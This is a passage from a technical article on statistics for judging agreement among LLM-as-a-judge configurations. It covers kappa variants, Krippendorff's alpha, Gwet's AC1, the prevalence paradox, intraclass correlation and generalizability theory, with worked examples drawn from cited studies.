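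Kappa can rise when one configuration becomes harsher than the other, even if percent agreement stays the same. Suppose A and B agree on 30 harmful and 30 safe responses out of 100, and each calls 20 of the other 40 harmful while the other calls them safe. Both harmful rates are 50%, and kappa is 0.20. Now suppose A calls all 40 disputed responses harmful and B calls them all safe. The harmful rates become 70% and 30%, so the spread of means rises from zero to 40 points, but kappa rises to 0.31. This happens because shuffled labels match less often when the two configurations favour different labels, which lowers $p_e$. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves more generally that, for a given percent agreement, kappa is lower for judges with similar label rates than for judges with different ones. An older coefficient, Scott's pi, avoids this by pooling the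 two configurations' labels before calculating chance agreement, and is 0.20 in both cases.

### Several configurations and ordered scores

Fleiss' kappa extends the pooled calculation to any number of configurations. Observed agreement, $p_o$, is the share of pairs of configurations that agree on an item, averaged over all items. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is the sum of the squared shares of each label in the whole table. Suppose three configurations label ten responses. They unanimously label two "harmful" and six "harmless", and they split two to one on the other two, once in each direction. Each split response has one agreeing pair out of three, so $p_o$ is (8 + 2/3)/10, or 0.867. Nine of the 30 labels are "harmful", so $p_e$ is 0.58 and kappa is 0.68.

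With yes-or-no verdicts, pairwise agreement among three or more configurations can't be zero, because at least two must give the same verdict. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, give the minimum for any number of annotators. For twelve it is 45%, which is the agreement when twelve prompts split six against six on every response. If only one of the twelve disagrees with the rest, agreement is 83%. Pairwise agreement therefore distinguishes the two cases, while the item spread is the same in both.

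Gwet's *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* shows that the commonly used variance formula for Fleiss' kappa does not give valid confidence intervals, although popular statistics packages include it. Resampling the items is a simple alternative. *Whose Safety?* (2026), in which two language models label research papers, computes its intervals from 2,000 such resamples.

Ordinary kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives each pair of scores a weight $w_{ab}$ that grows with the distance between them:

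$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\, o_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\, e_{ab}}$$

Here $o_{ab}$ is the share of items that receive score $a$ from one configuration and $b$ from the other, and $e_{ab}$ is the share expected after shuffling. Linear weights are the distance itself, $|a-b|$, and quadratic weights are its square. The following values are for 90 items on a three-grade scale, where each configuration uses each grade 30 times and they disagree on ten items:

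| The ten disagreements | Kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 1 against 3 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

For two configurations, the linear-weighted disagreement is again the mean item spread, so linear-weighted kappa is 1 minus the observed spread divided by the shuffled spread. Quadratic weights give large gaps more influence, much as variance does. No statistical rule determines the right weights, so a report of weighted kappa should name the ones it uses. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 healthcare studies and describes Cohen's kappa and the intraclass correlation as the common choices for categorical and ordinal ratings.

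### Krippendorff's alpha

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed one coefficient to replace the many that researchers in content analysis had to choose between. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, several kinds of scale and tables with gaps. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

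$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement between scores of the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement between scores drawn from the whole table regardless of item. Let $m_i$ be the number of scores that item $i$ received, and $M$ the total number of scores over all items with at least two. Then

$$D_o = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \frac{1}{m_i - 1}\sum_{c \ne c'} \delta(s_{ic}, s_{ic'}), \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{u \ne v}\delta(s_u, s_v)$$

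where $u$ and $v$ run over all $M$ pooled scores, and $\delta$ is a distance that the evaluator chooses. For unordered labels it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numerical scores it is usually the squared difference. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, describes software that also has distances for ordinal scores and for ratio scales, and accepts one that the user defines. The ratio distance requires a true zero, which few judge scales have.

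Suppose three configurations score one item 2, 2 and 3. A second item gets only 4 and 5 because one reply did not parse, and a third gets a single score of 1. The third item drops out because its score has nothing to be compared with, which leaves five scores. With squared differences, the observed disagreement $D_o$ is 0.8 and the disagreement expected by chance $D_e$ is 3.4, so Krippendorff's alpha is 0.76. The evaluator can keep the incomplete second item without inventing the missing score. But if the judge's replies tend to fail to parse on difficult items, alpha will be too high, because the missing scores are the ones most likely to disagree.

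For two configurations with unordered labels, alpha is almost the same as Scott's pi. Alpha is −0.05 in the skewed set and 0.80 in the balanced one, so switching from kappa to alpha doesn't change the contrast between the two sets.

Evaluators also compute alpha across repeated calls to the same judge, where it measures run-to-run noise. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, sampled five scores for each response and found alphas of 0.908 for GPT-4o and 0.806 for Llama 3.1 70B on a benchmark scored from 1 to 5. When GPT-4o scored another benchmark without a reference answer, its alpha was 0.869 if it wrote out its reasoning first and 0.647 if it gave the score directly.

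### The prevalence effect

The difference between the skewed and balanced sets comes entirely from how common the harmful label is. The sets in the table below all have five disagreements in each direction and differ only in the mix of responses on which the configurations agree. AC1 is an alternative to kappa proposed by the statistician Kilem Gwet.

| Harmful rate | Both harmful | Both safe | Kappa | AC1 |
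|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 20 | 70 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 5 | 85 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0 | 90 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described this pattern of high agreement with low kappa, which became known as the kappa paradox. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a teaching note on planning reliability studies, works through the same example and adds that a moderate imbalance lowers kappa only slightly. At 90% agreement, kappa is 0.76 when agreement on one label is 2.6 times as common as agreement on the other. Kappa falls steeply when one label is rare, as "harmful" usually is when a judge screens the replies of a well-behaved model.

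Kappa also becomes unstable when one label is rare. If B changes its verdict on one of the responses that only A called harmful, kappa rises from −0.05 to 0.13 in the skewed set but only from 0.80 to 0.82 in the balanced set.

### Is a low kappa an artefact?

Gwet has argued for more than twenty years that the fault lies with kappa. Gwet (2002), in *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment*, calls kappa and pi very unstable and often difficult to interpret, because both are so sensitive to prevalence. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

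$$AC_1 = \frac{p_o - \gamma}{1 - \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the average of the two configurations' harmful rates. Gwet's model assumes that each rater is certain about some items and tosses a fair coin for the others. Chance agreement is then the probability that the raters agree and at least one of them tossed a coin, which is half the probability that at least one did. Nobody can observe the coin tosses, so Gwet approximates that probability by $4\pi(1-\pi)$, on the reasoning that an even mix of labels may be a sign of guessing. For more than two labels, the chance term is the sum of $\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$ over the labels, divided by one less than their number. It never exceeds 0.5, as Zec and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, explain.

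In the skewed set $\gamma$ is 0.095, so AC1 is 0.89, which many researchers find easier to reconcile with 90% agreement. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, made an influential case for AC1 using diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients. Menzner and Leidner also cite simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than kappa.

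Some researchers who use LLM judges have switched from kappa for the same reason. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) compares GPT-4o with people on whether documents are relevant to a search. In groups of items where nearly all the labels were the same, kappa fell towards zero while AC1 still varied, so the study uses AC1 as its main measure. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a paper on recommending legal documents, makes the same argument for AC2, the version for ordered scores. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports AC1 and PABAK instead of kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. PABAK fixes chance agreement at 0.5. With two labels it equals $2p_o - 1$, so it adds no information to percent agreement.

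Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1 compares agreement with the wrong quantity, $\gamma = 2\pi(1-\pi)$. If two raters label independently and each says "harmful" at rate $\pi$, $\gamma$ is the probability that they disagree. As labels become more skewed, agreement by luck becomes more likely, but $\gamma$ falls, so AC1 rises for the same observed agreement. In their example, each rater labels 90% of the cases positive, and their negative labels never coincide. Agreement is 80%, the lowest possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

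The skewed set is the same kind of case. Two configurations that each label five of 100 responses "harmful" can disagree on at most ten, and A and B disagree on exactly ten. Their AC1 of 0.89 is therefore the lowest that their label rates allow. Two configurations that each labelled a random 5% of responses harmful would be expected to score slightly higher, at about 0.90. The coin-toss model also fits the balanced set poorly. Gwet's approximation implies that, on every item, at least one configuration was guessing, but then they would agree about half the time, not 90%.

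A better argument for calling a low kappa an artefact is that kappa can change while the judges stay the same. Suppose two configurations each identify the true label 95% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 90.5% of responses regardless of how many are truly harmful, but kappa is 0.81 if half are harmful and 0.45 if 5% are. Anyone who reads kappa as a property of the judge will wrongly conclude from the drop that the judge got worse.

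But the labels did become less dependable for anyone acting on the flags. When 5% of responses are harmful, each configuration correctly flags 4.75% of the responses and wrongly flags another 4.75%, so half its flags are false alarms. Kappa describes the labels on a particular set of items, and it is a mistake to treat it as a fixed trait of the configurations.

Norman and colleagues describe an extreme case in RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,981 response pairs in which people have marked the better response. The usual loading code always puts that response in position A. The correct label is then "A" for every pair, and kappa is exactly zero for every judge, however many pairs it gets right. With the positions randomised, the 21 judges' kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898. The zeros could fairly be called an artefact of the loading code, but they were also a warning that, without randomisation,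 a judge could get a perfect score by always answering "A".

A low kappa on skewed labels therefore means that the data contain little evidence that the configurations can tell the labels apart, not that they can't. To find out whether they can, the evaluator needs more responses with the rare label. Until then, it helps to report agreement separately for each label, as Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested. Agreement on "harmful" is twice the number of responses that both configurations call harmful, divided by the total number of "harmful" labels they give. In the skewed set it is 0%, while agreement on "safe" is 95%. Both are 90% in the balanced set.

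Whether agreement on the most common label should count depends on the task. Menzner and Leidner use the example of a drawing that can look like a rabbit or a duck. People who disagree about which animal it shows will still agree that it doesn't show a horse, and adding more irrelevant animals to the list of labels inflates their agreement. An aircraft inspector's checklist is also mostly blank, but each blank box means that a part is sound. A judge that checks replies against a long list of possible faults could resemble either case. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting raw agreement and label frequencies with it, so that nobody picks the most flattering coefficient afterwards.

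### The gap between agreement and kappa for 21 judges

Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judge models from nine providers, using human labels as the second rater. They ran the models at temperature 0 and suppressed any built-in reasoning. On 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than kappa, with an average gap of 38.6. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers, and about 10 on RewardBench.

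Norman and colleagues attribute the large gap on MT-Bench to chance agreement of about one third, since its labels are a balanced mix of A, B and tie. Their own figures do not fit this. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.849 - 0.511}{1 - 0.511} \approx 0.69$$

Kappa would have been 0.77 if chance agreement were one third, and 0.70 with balanced binary labels. For chance agreement to reach 0.69 with two labels, the judge and the people would each have to choose the same label about 81% of the time.

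The two figures probably cover different items. The agreement figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to 67% agreement over all comparisons. This is close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found between GPT-4 and human experts on the same benchmark with ties included. Without ties, they found 85%. If both assumptions hold, about half of the gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from including ties and the other half from correcting for chance.

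Norman and colleagues also conclude that the size of the gap depends on the benchmark and not on the judge. But on JudgeBench it ran from 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 38.5 for Mixtral 8x22B. When both figures cover the same items, the gap is

$$p_o - \kappa = (1 - p_o)\,\frac{p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

With balanced binary labels the fraction is 1, so the gap equals the judge's disagreement rate. Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with 4.4% of the JudgeBench labels and Mixtral with 34.4%, which accounts for most of the difference between their gaps. The gaps on RewardBench are small mainly because the judges matched 83–96% of its labels. Reporting kappa next to raw agreement is still a good recommendation, provided both come from the same items.

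### Verbal labels for kappa

Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, though they thought the scale was a useful guide.

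The labels can change even when the number of disagreements stays the same. With ten disagreements per 100 responses, agreement is "substantial" at a harmful rate of 50%, "moderate" at 10% and "poor" at 5%. In the three-grade example, quadratic weights change 0.83 to either 0.92 or 0.67. Applying the scale to AC1 is worse, since AC1 is usually higher than kappa and the skewed set would count as "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke advise against using the scale this way, and so does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. The labels also don't show how much disagreement an evaluation can tolerate, which depends on how people will use the scores.

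### A spread has no chance term

The max-minus-min spread is not corrected for chance, so it can be small just because the configurations all use one grade often, which also raises $r_{WG}$. If two configurations each gave a 5 to a random 79% of the items, both would give a 5 to about 62% of them by chance, and the spread on those items would be zero.

Shuffling provides a chance baseline for the mean item spread with any number of configurations. The evaluator randomly reorders each configuration's scores among the items, recalculates the mean item spread, and repeats this many times. If the real spread is about as large as the shuffled ones, the scores provide little evidence that the configurations respond to the same differences between items. Shuffling doesn't work for the spread of means, because reordering a configuration's scores leaves their average unchanged.

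On the other hand, a spread requires no assumptions about guessing, and it is defined even when every label is the same. Kappa is then zero divided by zero, a problem that *Whose Safety?* encountered with a group of papers that all had the same label by design. A spread of means also measures a difference in severity directly, whereas kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.31 when the gap between two rates of harmful labels grew from zero to 40 percentage points.

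In the skewed set, A and B give the same harmful rate, so the spread is zero and either could be used to publish that rate. They are not interchangeable for blocking responses, because each would block five of the 100, with no overlap.

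## How can severity differences, reordering and random noise be told apart?

Subtracting a constant corrects a severity difference, and averaging repeated calls reduces noise, but neither removes reordering. An evaluator therefore needs to know which of the three is present. Kappa and alpha combine all three into one number. The intraclass correlation (ICC) can separate severity from the other two, and generalizability theory can separate all three if the data include repeated calls.

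### Two forms of the intraclass correlation

The ICC treats every score as a sum of four parts:

$$s_{ic} = \mu + a_i + b_c + e_{ic}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how far item $i$ lies above or below it, $b_c$ is the leniency of configuration $c$, and $e_{ic}$ is whatever remains. If the last three parts have variances $\sigma_i^2$, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the consistency and absolute forms are

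$$ICC_C = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_e^2}, \qquad ICC_A = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

The consistency form ignores severity differences, while the absolute form counts them as error. Both forms count reordering and noise as error but can't separate them, because with only one score per cell both effects end up in $e_{ic}$.

To estimate the variances from $n$ items and $k$ configurations, the evaluator calculates three mean squares. $MS_i$ is $k$ times the variance of the row averages, $MS_c$ is $n$ times the variance of the column averages, and $MS_e$ is the sum of the squared remainders divided by $(n-1)(k-1)$. Then

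$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{MS_i - MS_e}{k}, \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{MS_c - MS_e}{n}, \qquad \sigma_e^2 = MS_e$$

In the following example, configuration B scores every item two points higher than A. Configuration C uses the same four scores as A but swaps them between neighbouring items.

| Item | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 6 |

| | A and B | A and C |
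|---|---|---|
| Mean item spread | 2 | 2 |
| Spread of means | 2 | 0 |
| Consistency ICC | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Absolute ICC | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The mean item spread is the same for both pairs, although B differs from A only in severity and C differs only in order. The spread of means detects only the severity difference, and the consistency ICC detects only the reordering. (For A and C, the estimate of $\sigma_c^2$ is slightly negative, and the table follows the usual practice of setting it to zero.)

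Statistical software offers many versions of the ICC. Shrout and Fleiss described six in 1979, and McGraw and Wong extended the list to ten in 1996. In Shrout and Fleiss's notation, ICC(2,1) is the absolute form and ICC(3,1) the consistency form. The "1" means the coefficient applies to a single score. A "k" in its place means it applies to the average of $k$ configurations. Averaging divides the error variance by $k$, which raises the coefficient. For A and C, switching from the single-score version to the average version would raise the consistency ICC from 0.60 to 0.75 on the same scores, so a report should state which version it uses.

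Real judges can differ greatly in severity while looking alike on measures that ignore it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judge models score 977 essays by Brazilian students on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges' correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average. Recalibrating the judges on a sample of human-scored essays removed these differences in severity, but not the disagreements about particular essays.

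### Repeated calls

To separate noise from reordering, an evaluator needs at least two readings from the same configuration. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) took 50 readings on each of 29 questions and calculated an absolute ICC across them of 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini. Each judge's readings all come from one configuration, so the remaining 23% and 42% of the variance is noise. The paper also reports that 44.7% of the variance is noise for both judges together. That is more than either judge's own share, so the pooled figure probably includes differences between the judges.

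*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares noise with the differences between judges. When one judge scored the same output ten times, the standard deviation was between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the metric. Across three judges, it was between 0.100 and 0.221. *MÖVE* describes the variance between judges as two to four times larger, but that is the ratio of the standard deviations. The variances differ by a factor of about 5 to 17. Some of the difference between judges is severity, since Mistral-Large-3's average faithfulness score was 0.075 higher than GPT-4o Mini's. A standard deviation across judges can't show how much of the rest is reordering.

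### Generalizability theory

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book. The theory extends the ICC by splitting a configuration into facets, which are the conditions the evaluator varies, such as the prompt, the judge model and the run. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which applies the theory to brand recommendations by language models, notes that the ICC is a special case of it.

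Suppose model $m$ scores item $i$ under prompt $p$ on run $r$. The score is again a sum:

$$s_{ipmr} = \mu + a_i + \underbrace{b_p + b_m + b_{pm}}_{\text{severity}} + \underbrace{g_{ip} + g_{im} + g_{ipm}}_{\text{reordering}} + \underbrace{e_{ipmr}}_{\text{noise}}$$

The terms $b_p$ and $b_m$ are the average leniency of a prompt and of a model, and $b_{pm}$ is the extra leniency of a particular prompt-model pair. The term $g_{im}$ is how much higher or lower model $m$ scores item $i$ than the model's general leniency would predict. Each term has its own variance, called a variance component, and the evaluator estimates all the components together.

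The combination term $b_{pm}$ can matter more than the prompt's average effect. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the prompting strategy accounts for 1.2% of the variance in scores, the judge model for 8.7%, and the combination of the two for 5.6%. Gemma 27B scored much lower than the other models when the prompt contained no examples, but fell within their range under other strategies. Averaging each strategy's scores over all the judges would have hidden most of this effect.

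The theory has two coefficients, which correspond to the two forms of the ICC. Suppose the evaluator averages each item's scores over $n_p$ prompts, $n_m$ models and $n_r$ runs of each combination. The relative error variance contains only the terms that can change the order of the items:

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{ip}^2}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma_{im}^2}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma_{ipm}^2}{n_p n_m} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_p n_m n_r}$$

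The absolute error variance adds the severity terms:

$$\sigma_\Delta^2 = \sigma_\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma_{pm}^2}{n_p n_m}$$

The relative coefficient, $\sigma_i^2/(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_\delta^2)$, suits scores used only to rank items. The absolute coefficient, $\sigma_i^2/(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2)$, suits scores compared with a pass mark or with results from another configuration.

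Once the evaluator has estimated the components, they can use the same formulas to predict how reliable other designs would be. This planning step is called a decision study. Adding runs reduces only the noise term, while adding models reduces every term that involves the model, including noise.

### A worked example with simulated scores

To illustrate the method, Kishore chose the variances in advance and generated simulated scores from them. In the simulation, three models score 120 written requests by learners of English. Each model scores every request from 0 to 5, five times under each of four prompts, which makes 7,200 scores.

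| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between responses | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Severity: prompts | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Severity: models | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Severity: prompt–model combinations | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Reordering: prompts | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Reordering: models | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Reordering: prompt–model combinations | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Noise | 0.108 | 6.7% |

The components explain why repeated runs of one configuration reach an alpha of .91 to .94 while the relative coefficient for a single score is only .74 (the absolute one is .67). A configuration that favours certain responses favours them on every run, so an evaluator who looks only at repeated runs counts that preference as a real difference between responses. Adding the three reordering components to the first row of the table gives 1.367, and 1.367/(1.367 + 0.108) is .93, the middle of the range for alpha.

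The decision study predicts the following coefficients:

| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per response | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | .84 | .78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | .87 | .82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 | .84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | .93 | .90 |

Running two prompts on each of two models takes four calls and reaches .88, while running one configuration five times reaches only .78. Even unlimited runs would reach only about .80, because repeating a configuration does not reduce the reordering. Unlimited prompts with a single model would reach about .88. These limits depend on the components, so a judge with more noise and less reordering would benefit more from repeated runs.

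The coefficients also depend on whether the evaluator wants the results to hold for other models. The figures above are calculated as if the three models were a sample from all acceptable models. If an evaluation will always use the same three, their shared preferences become part of what it measures. For four prompts and three models, the relative coefficient then rises from .93 to .98, but the higher figure applies only to that panel's judgments.

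### What the spreads detect

In Kishore's data, severity differences account for about 8.6% of the variance and reordering for about 17.2%. The spread of means detects the severity differences but mostly misses the reordering, which almost cancels out when scores are averaged over 120 responses.

The spread of means can also mislead an evaluator about which facet matters more. Average scores run from 2.41 to 2.97 across the three models and from 2.47 to 3.04 across the four prompts, so the two spreads are nearly equal, at 0.56 and 0.57. But the variance from reordering of the responses is three times as large across models as across prompts.

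The item spread includes all the disagreement but doesn't show how much comes from severity differences, reordering or noise. If the terms are roughly normal, two configurations with different prompts and different models would have a mean item spread of about 0.82 points. Without severity differences it would be about 0.70, and with noise alone about 0.37. The spreads that each cause would produce alone don't sum to 0.82, because the causes combine by adding their variances.

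None of these measures would reveal the fault that Kishore built into the data, which is that the simulated judges reward length much more than the simulated human raters do. All the judges share this bias, so it doesn't make them disagree more. Its effect on the scores is counted as a real difference between responses, which raises both coefficients. The variance between responses is 1.089 in the judges' scores and 0.871 in the human scores.

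The usual comparisons with human scores don't reveal the bias either. The average score over the 12 configurations correlates with the average human score at .88, and the two means are almost equal. Kishore finds the bias by subtracting the human score from the judges' score for each response and checking whether the difference depends on length. This difference rises by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. Because the bias was planted, the example shows that agreement measures can miss such a fault, but it doesn't show how often real judges have one.

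### Evidence from real scores

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, used real essays by 30 university students of Chinese. Each student wrote two stories and two emails for Advanced Placement exam tasks. Two trained human raters and seven language models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored every essay from 0 to 6.

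Averaged over tasks, the models differed less in severity than the human raters did, with a variance of 0.036 for stories and zero for emails, compared with 0.091 and 0.096 for the human raters. But the models disagreed more about which students had written better. The variance specific to each combination of rater, student and task, which also includes noise, was 0.311 for stories and 0.396 for emails, compared with 0.068 and 0.088 for the human raters. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the relative coefficient was .71 for the models and .81 for the human raters, so comparing average severity alone would have favoured the less reliable group.

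The models also look uniform partly because their severity is averaged across tasks, and a model that was harsh on one task was often not harsh on another. The severity variance on a single task is the sum of the general component and the task-specific component. For the models, this is 0.106 for stories and 0.188 for emails, compared with 0.091 and 0.100 for the human raters. The human figures are rough because there were only two human raters.

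The email scores also show how much a coefficient depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. The estimated correlation between two models scoring the same email task was .65. When Song and colleagues also counted the choice of task as a source of error, the coefficient fell to .29. The higher figure is right for judging that particular email, but the lower one is right for judging how well the student writes emails in general. A benchmark that uses a few prompts to measure a chatbot's general ability likewise needs a coefficient that counts the choice of prompts as a source of error.

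Severity can also be the larger problem. In the Brazilian essays, differences in severity between judges made up 16.7% of the variance, more than any other source except the essays themselves. Kishore's simulated judges show the opposite pattern, so evaluators have to estimate the variance components for the judges and items they are using.

Published shares of variance are comparable only if they describe the same kind of score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models rate 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Severity differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the benchmark's average score, judges' disagreements about particular responses 16.7%, and combinations of prompt wording and judge 12.4%. Prompt wording alone made up less than 0.5%. The shares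 would be different for single scores, because averaging over many items shrinks reordering and noise but not severity differences.

By Kishore's components, severity makes up 8.6% of the variance of a single score, but about 92% of the variance of an average over 120 responses scored by one configuration. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports a similar share for real judges, more than 94% of the variance of a benchmark average on MT-Bench. An evaluator who publishes an average should therefore worry most about severity, even if reordering is the larger problem for single items.

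The planning step leads to similar choices for Messing's data and Kishore's. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would reduce the standard error of the average by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and running every combination eight times would reduce it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Estimates of variance components are imprecise when a facet has only a few levels. With three models, Kishore's 95% interval for the variance of model severity runs from 0.020 to 4.136. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found the same problem with real data. They had 16 language models rate mathematics lessons under three kinds of prompt, then decomposed the squared difference between each rating and a measure of how much the teacher's students learned. The kind of prompt accounted for an estimated 2%, with a 95% interval from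 0 to 58%. The interval for the choice of model, which had 16 levels, was narrower, from 2% to 18%. These are shares of error against an outside standard, so they can't be compared directly with the other studies' shares.

### Giving each prompt its own parameters

Generalizability theory treats scores as numbers with equal gaps between them. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, instead models the probability of each grade. One version, the many-facet Rasch model, gives each rater a severity on the same scale as the quality of the items. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to summaries that several judges grade from 1 to 5 on several dimensions:

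$$\log\frac{P(\text{grade } k+1)}{P(\text{grade } k)} = \theta_i - \rho_c - \delta_d - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_c$ is the severity of judge $c$, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score well on dimension $d$, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of moving from grade $k$ to the next. An evaluator can use the model to find each judge's severity and adjust for it. But the model assumes all judges distinguish good summaries from bad ones equally well.

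Choi and colleagues use a graded response model, which drops that assumption. They apply it to one judge at a time and give each variant of the prompt its own parameters, while the quality of each item is the same for all the variants:

$$P(s_{ip} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_i - \beta_{pk})}}$$

The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which an item has an even chance of getting grade $k$ or higher under prompt $p$. The discrimination $\alpha_p$ is how sharply that chance rises with quality. With a threshold of 0 and a discrimination of 2, an item with a quality of 1 has an 88% chance of reaching the grade. A harsher prompt with a threshold of 1 lowers the chance to 50%. If the threshold stays at 0 but the discrimination falls to 0.5, the chance is 62% and rises only slowly with quality.

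Severity differences therefore appear in the thresholds. Low discrimination means the scores depend only loosely on the shared quality, which could be due to noise or reordering. The model has no separate term for a preference that only one variant has, such as a preference for longer answers. Repeated calls would help separate noise from reordering, as they do in generalizability theory.

Choi and colleagues summarize each judge's results with two statistics. For the first, they group the items by the score they received under one prompt variant, measure how much the estimated quality varies within each group, and average over the groups. They do this for the original prompt and its three edited versions, then divide the standard deviation of the four averages by their mean. A value below 0.10 counts as consistent. GPT-4o had a value of 0.05 when it scored the relevance of summaries, while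 Gemini 2.5 Flash had values of 1.00 or more on all six image-scoring tests. The statistic compares how tightly the variants group the items, so a judge can still get a low value when one variant is harsher than the others.

The second statistic, marginal reliability, is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. It was at least 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same six image tests, so it doesn't detect the sensitivity to wording that the first statistic showed. Choi and colleagues take a marginal reliability below 0.7 as a sign that the model is fundamentally unfit to judge. That reading is doubtful because the statistic also depends on how much the items differ in quality.

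### Range restriction

Every ratio of this kind compares the differences between items with the error, so the coefficient falls if the items become more alike and the error stays the same. Statisticians call this range restriction. In Kishore's example, the relative coefficient for a single score is 1.089/(1.089 + 0.386), or .74. If the responses varied half as much, their variance would be a quarter as large and the coefficient would be .41, although the configurations would disagree by as many points as before. Kappa falls for the same reason when one label is rare.

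Choi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When seven judges rated whether chatbot replies were understandable, their marginal reliabilities ranged from 0.34 to 0.53. The same judges reached 0.70 to 0.87 on whether the replies were engaging. It is unlikely that all seven are fundamentally unfit to judge understandability, which is the easier quality. Nearly all the replies may have been understandable, and the scale for that metric had only two grades.

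*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* measures the effect with KR-20, a coefficient for checklists of yes-or-no elements:

$$KR\text{-}20 = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s_X^2}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of elements, $p_j$ is the share of responses that satisfy element $j$, and $s_X^2$ is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 is high when responses that satisfy one element tend to satisfy the others. In the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten elements each and got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and would have been 0.5231 if every verdict had been correct, so the coefficient barely reflected the judge's errors.

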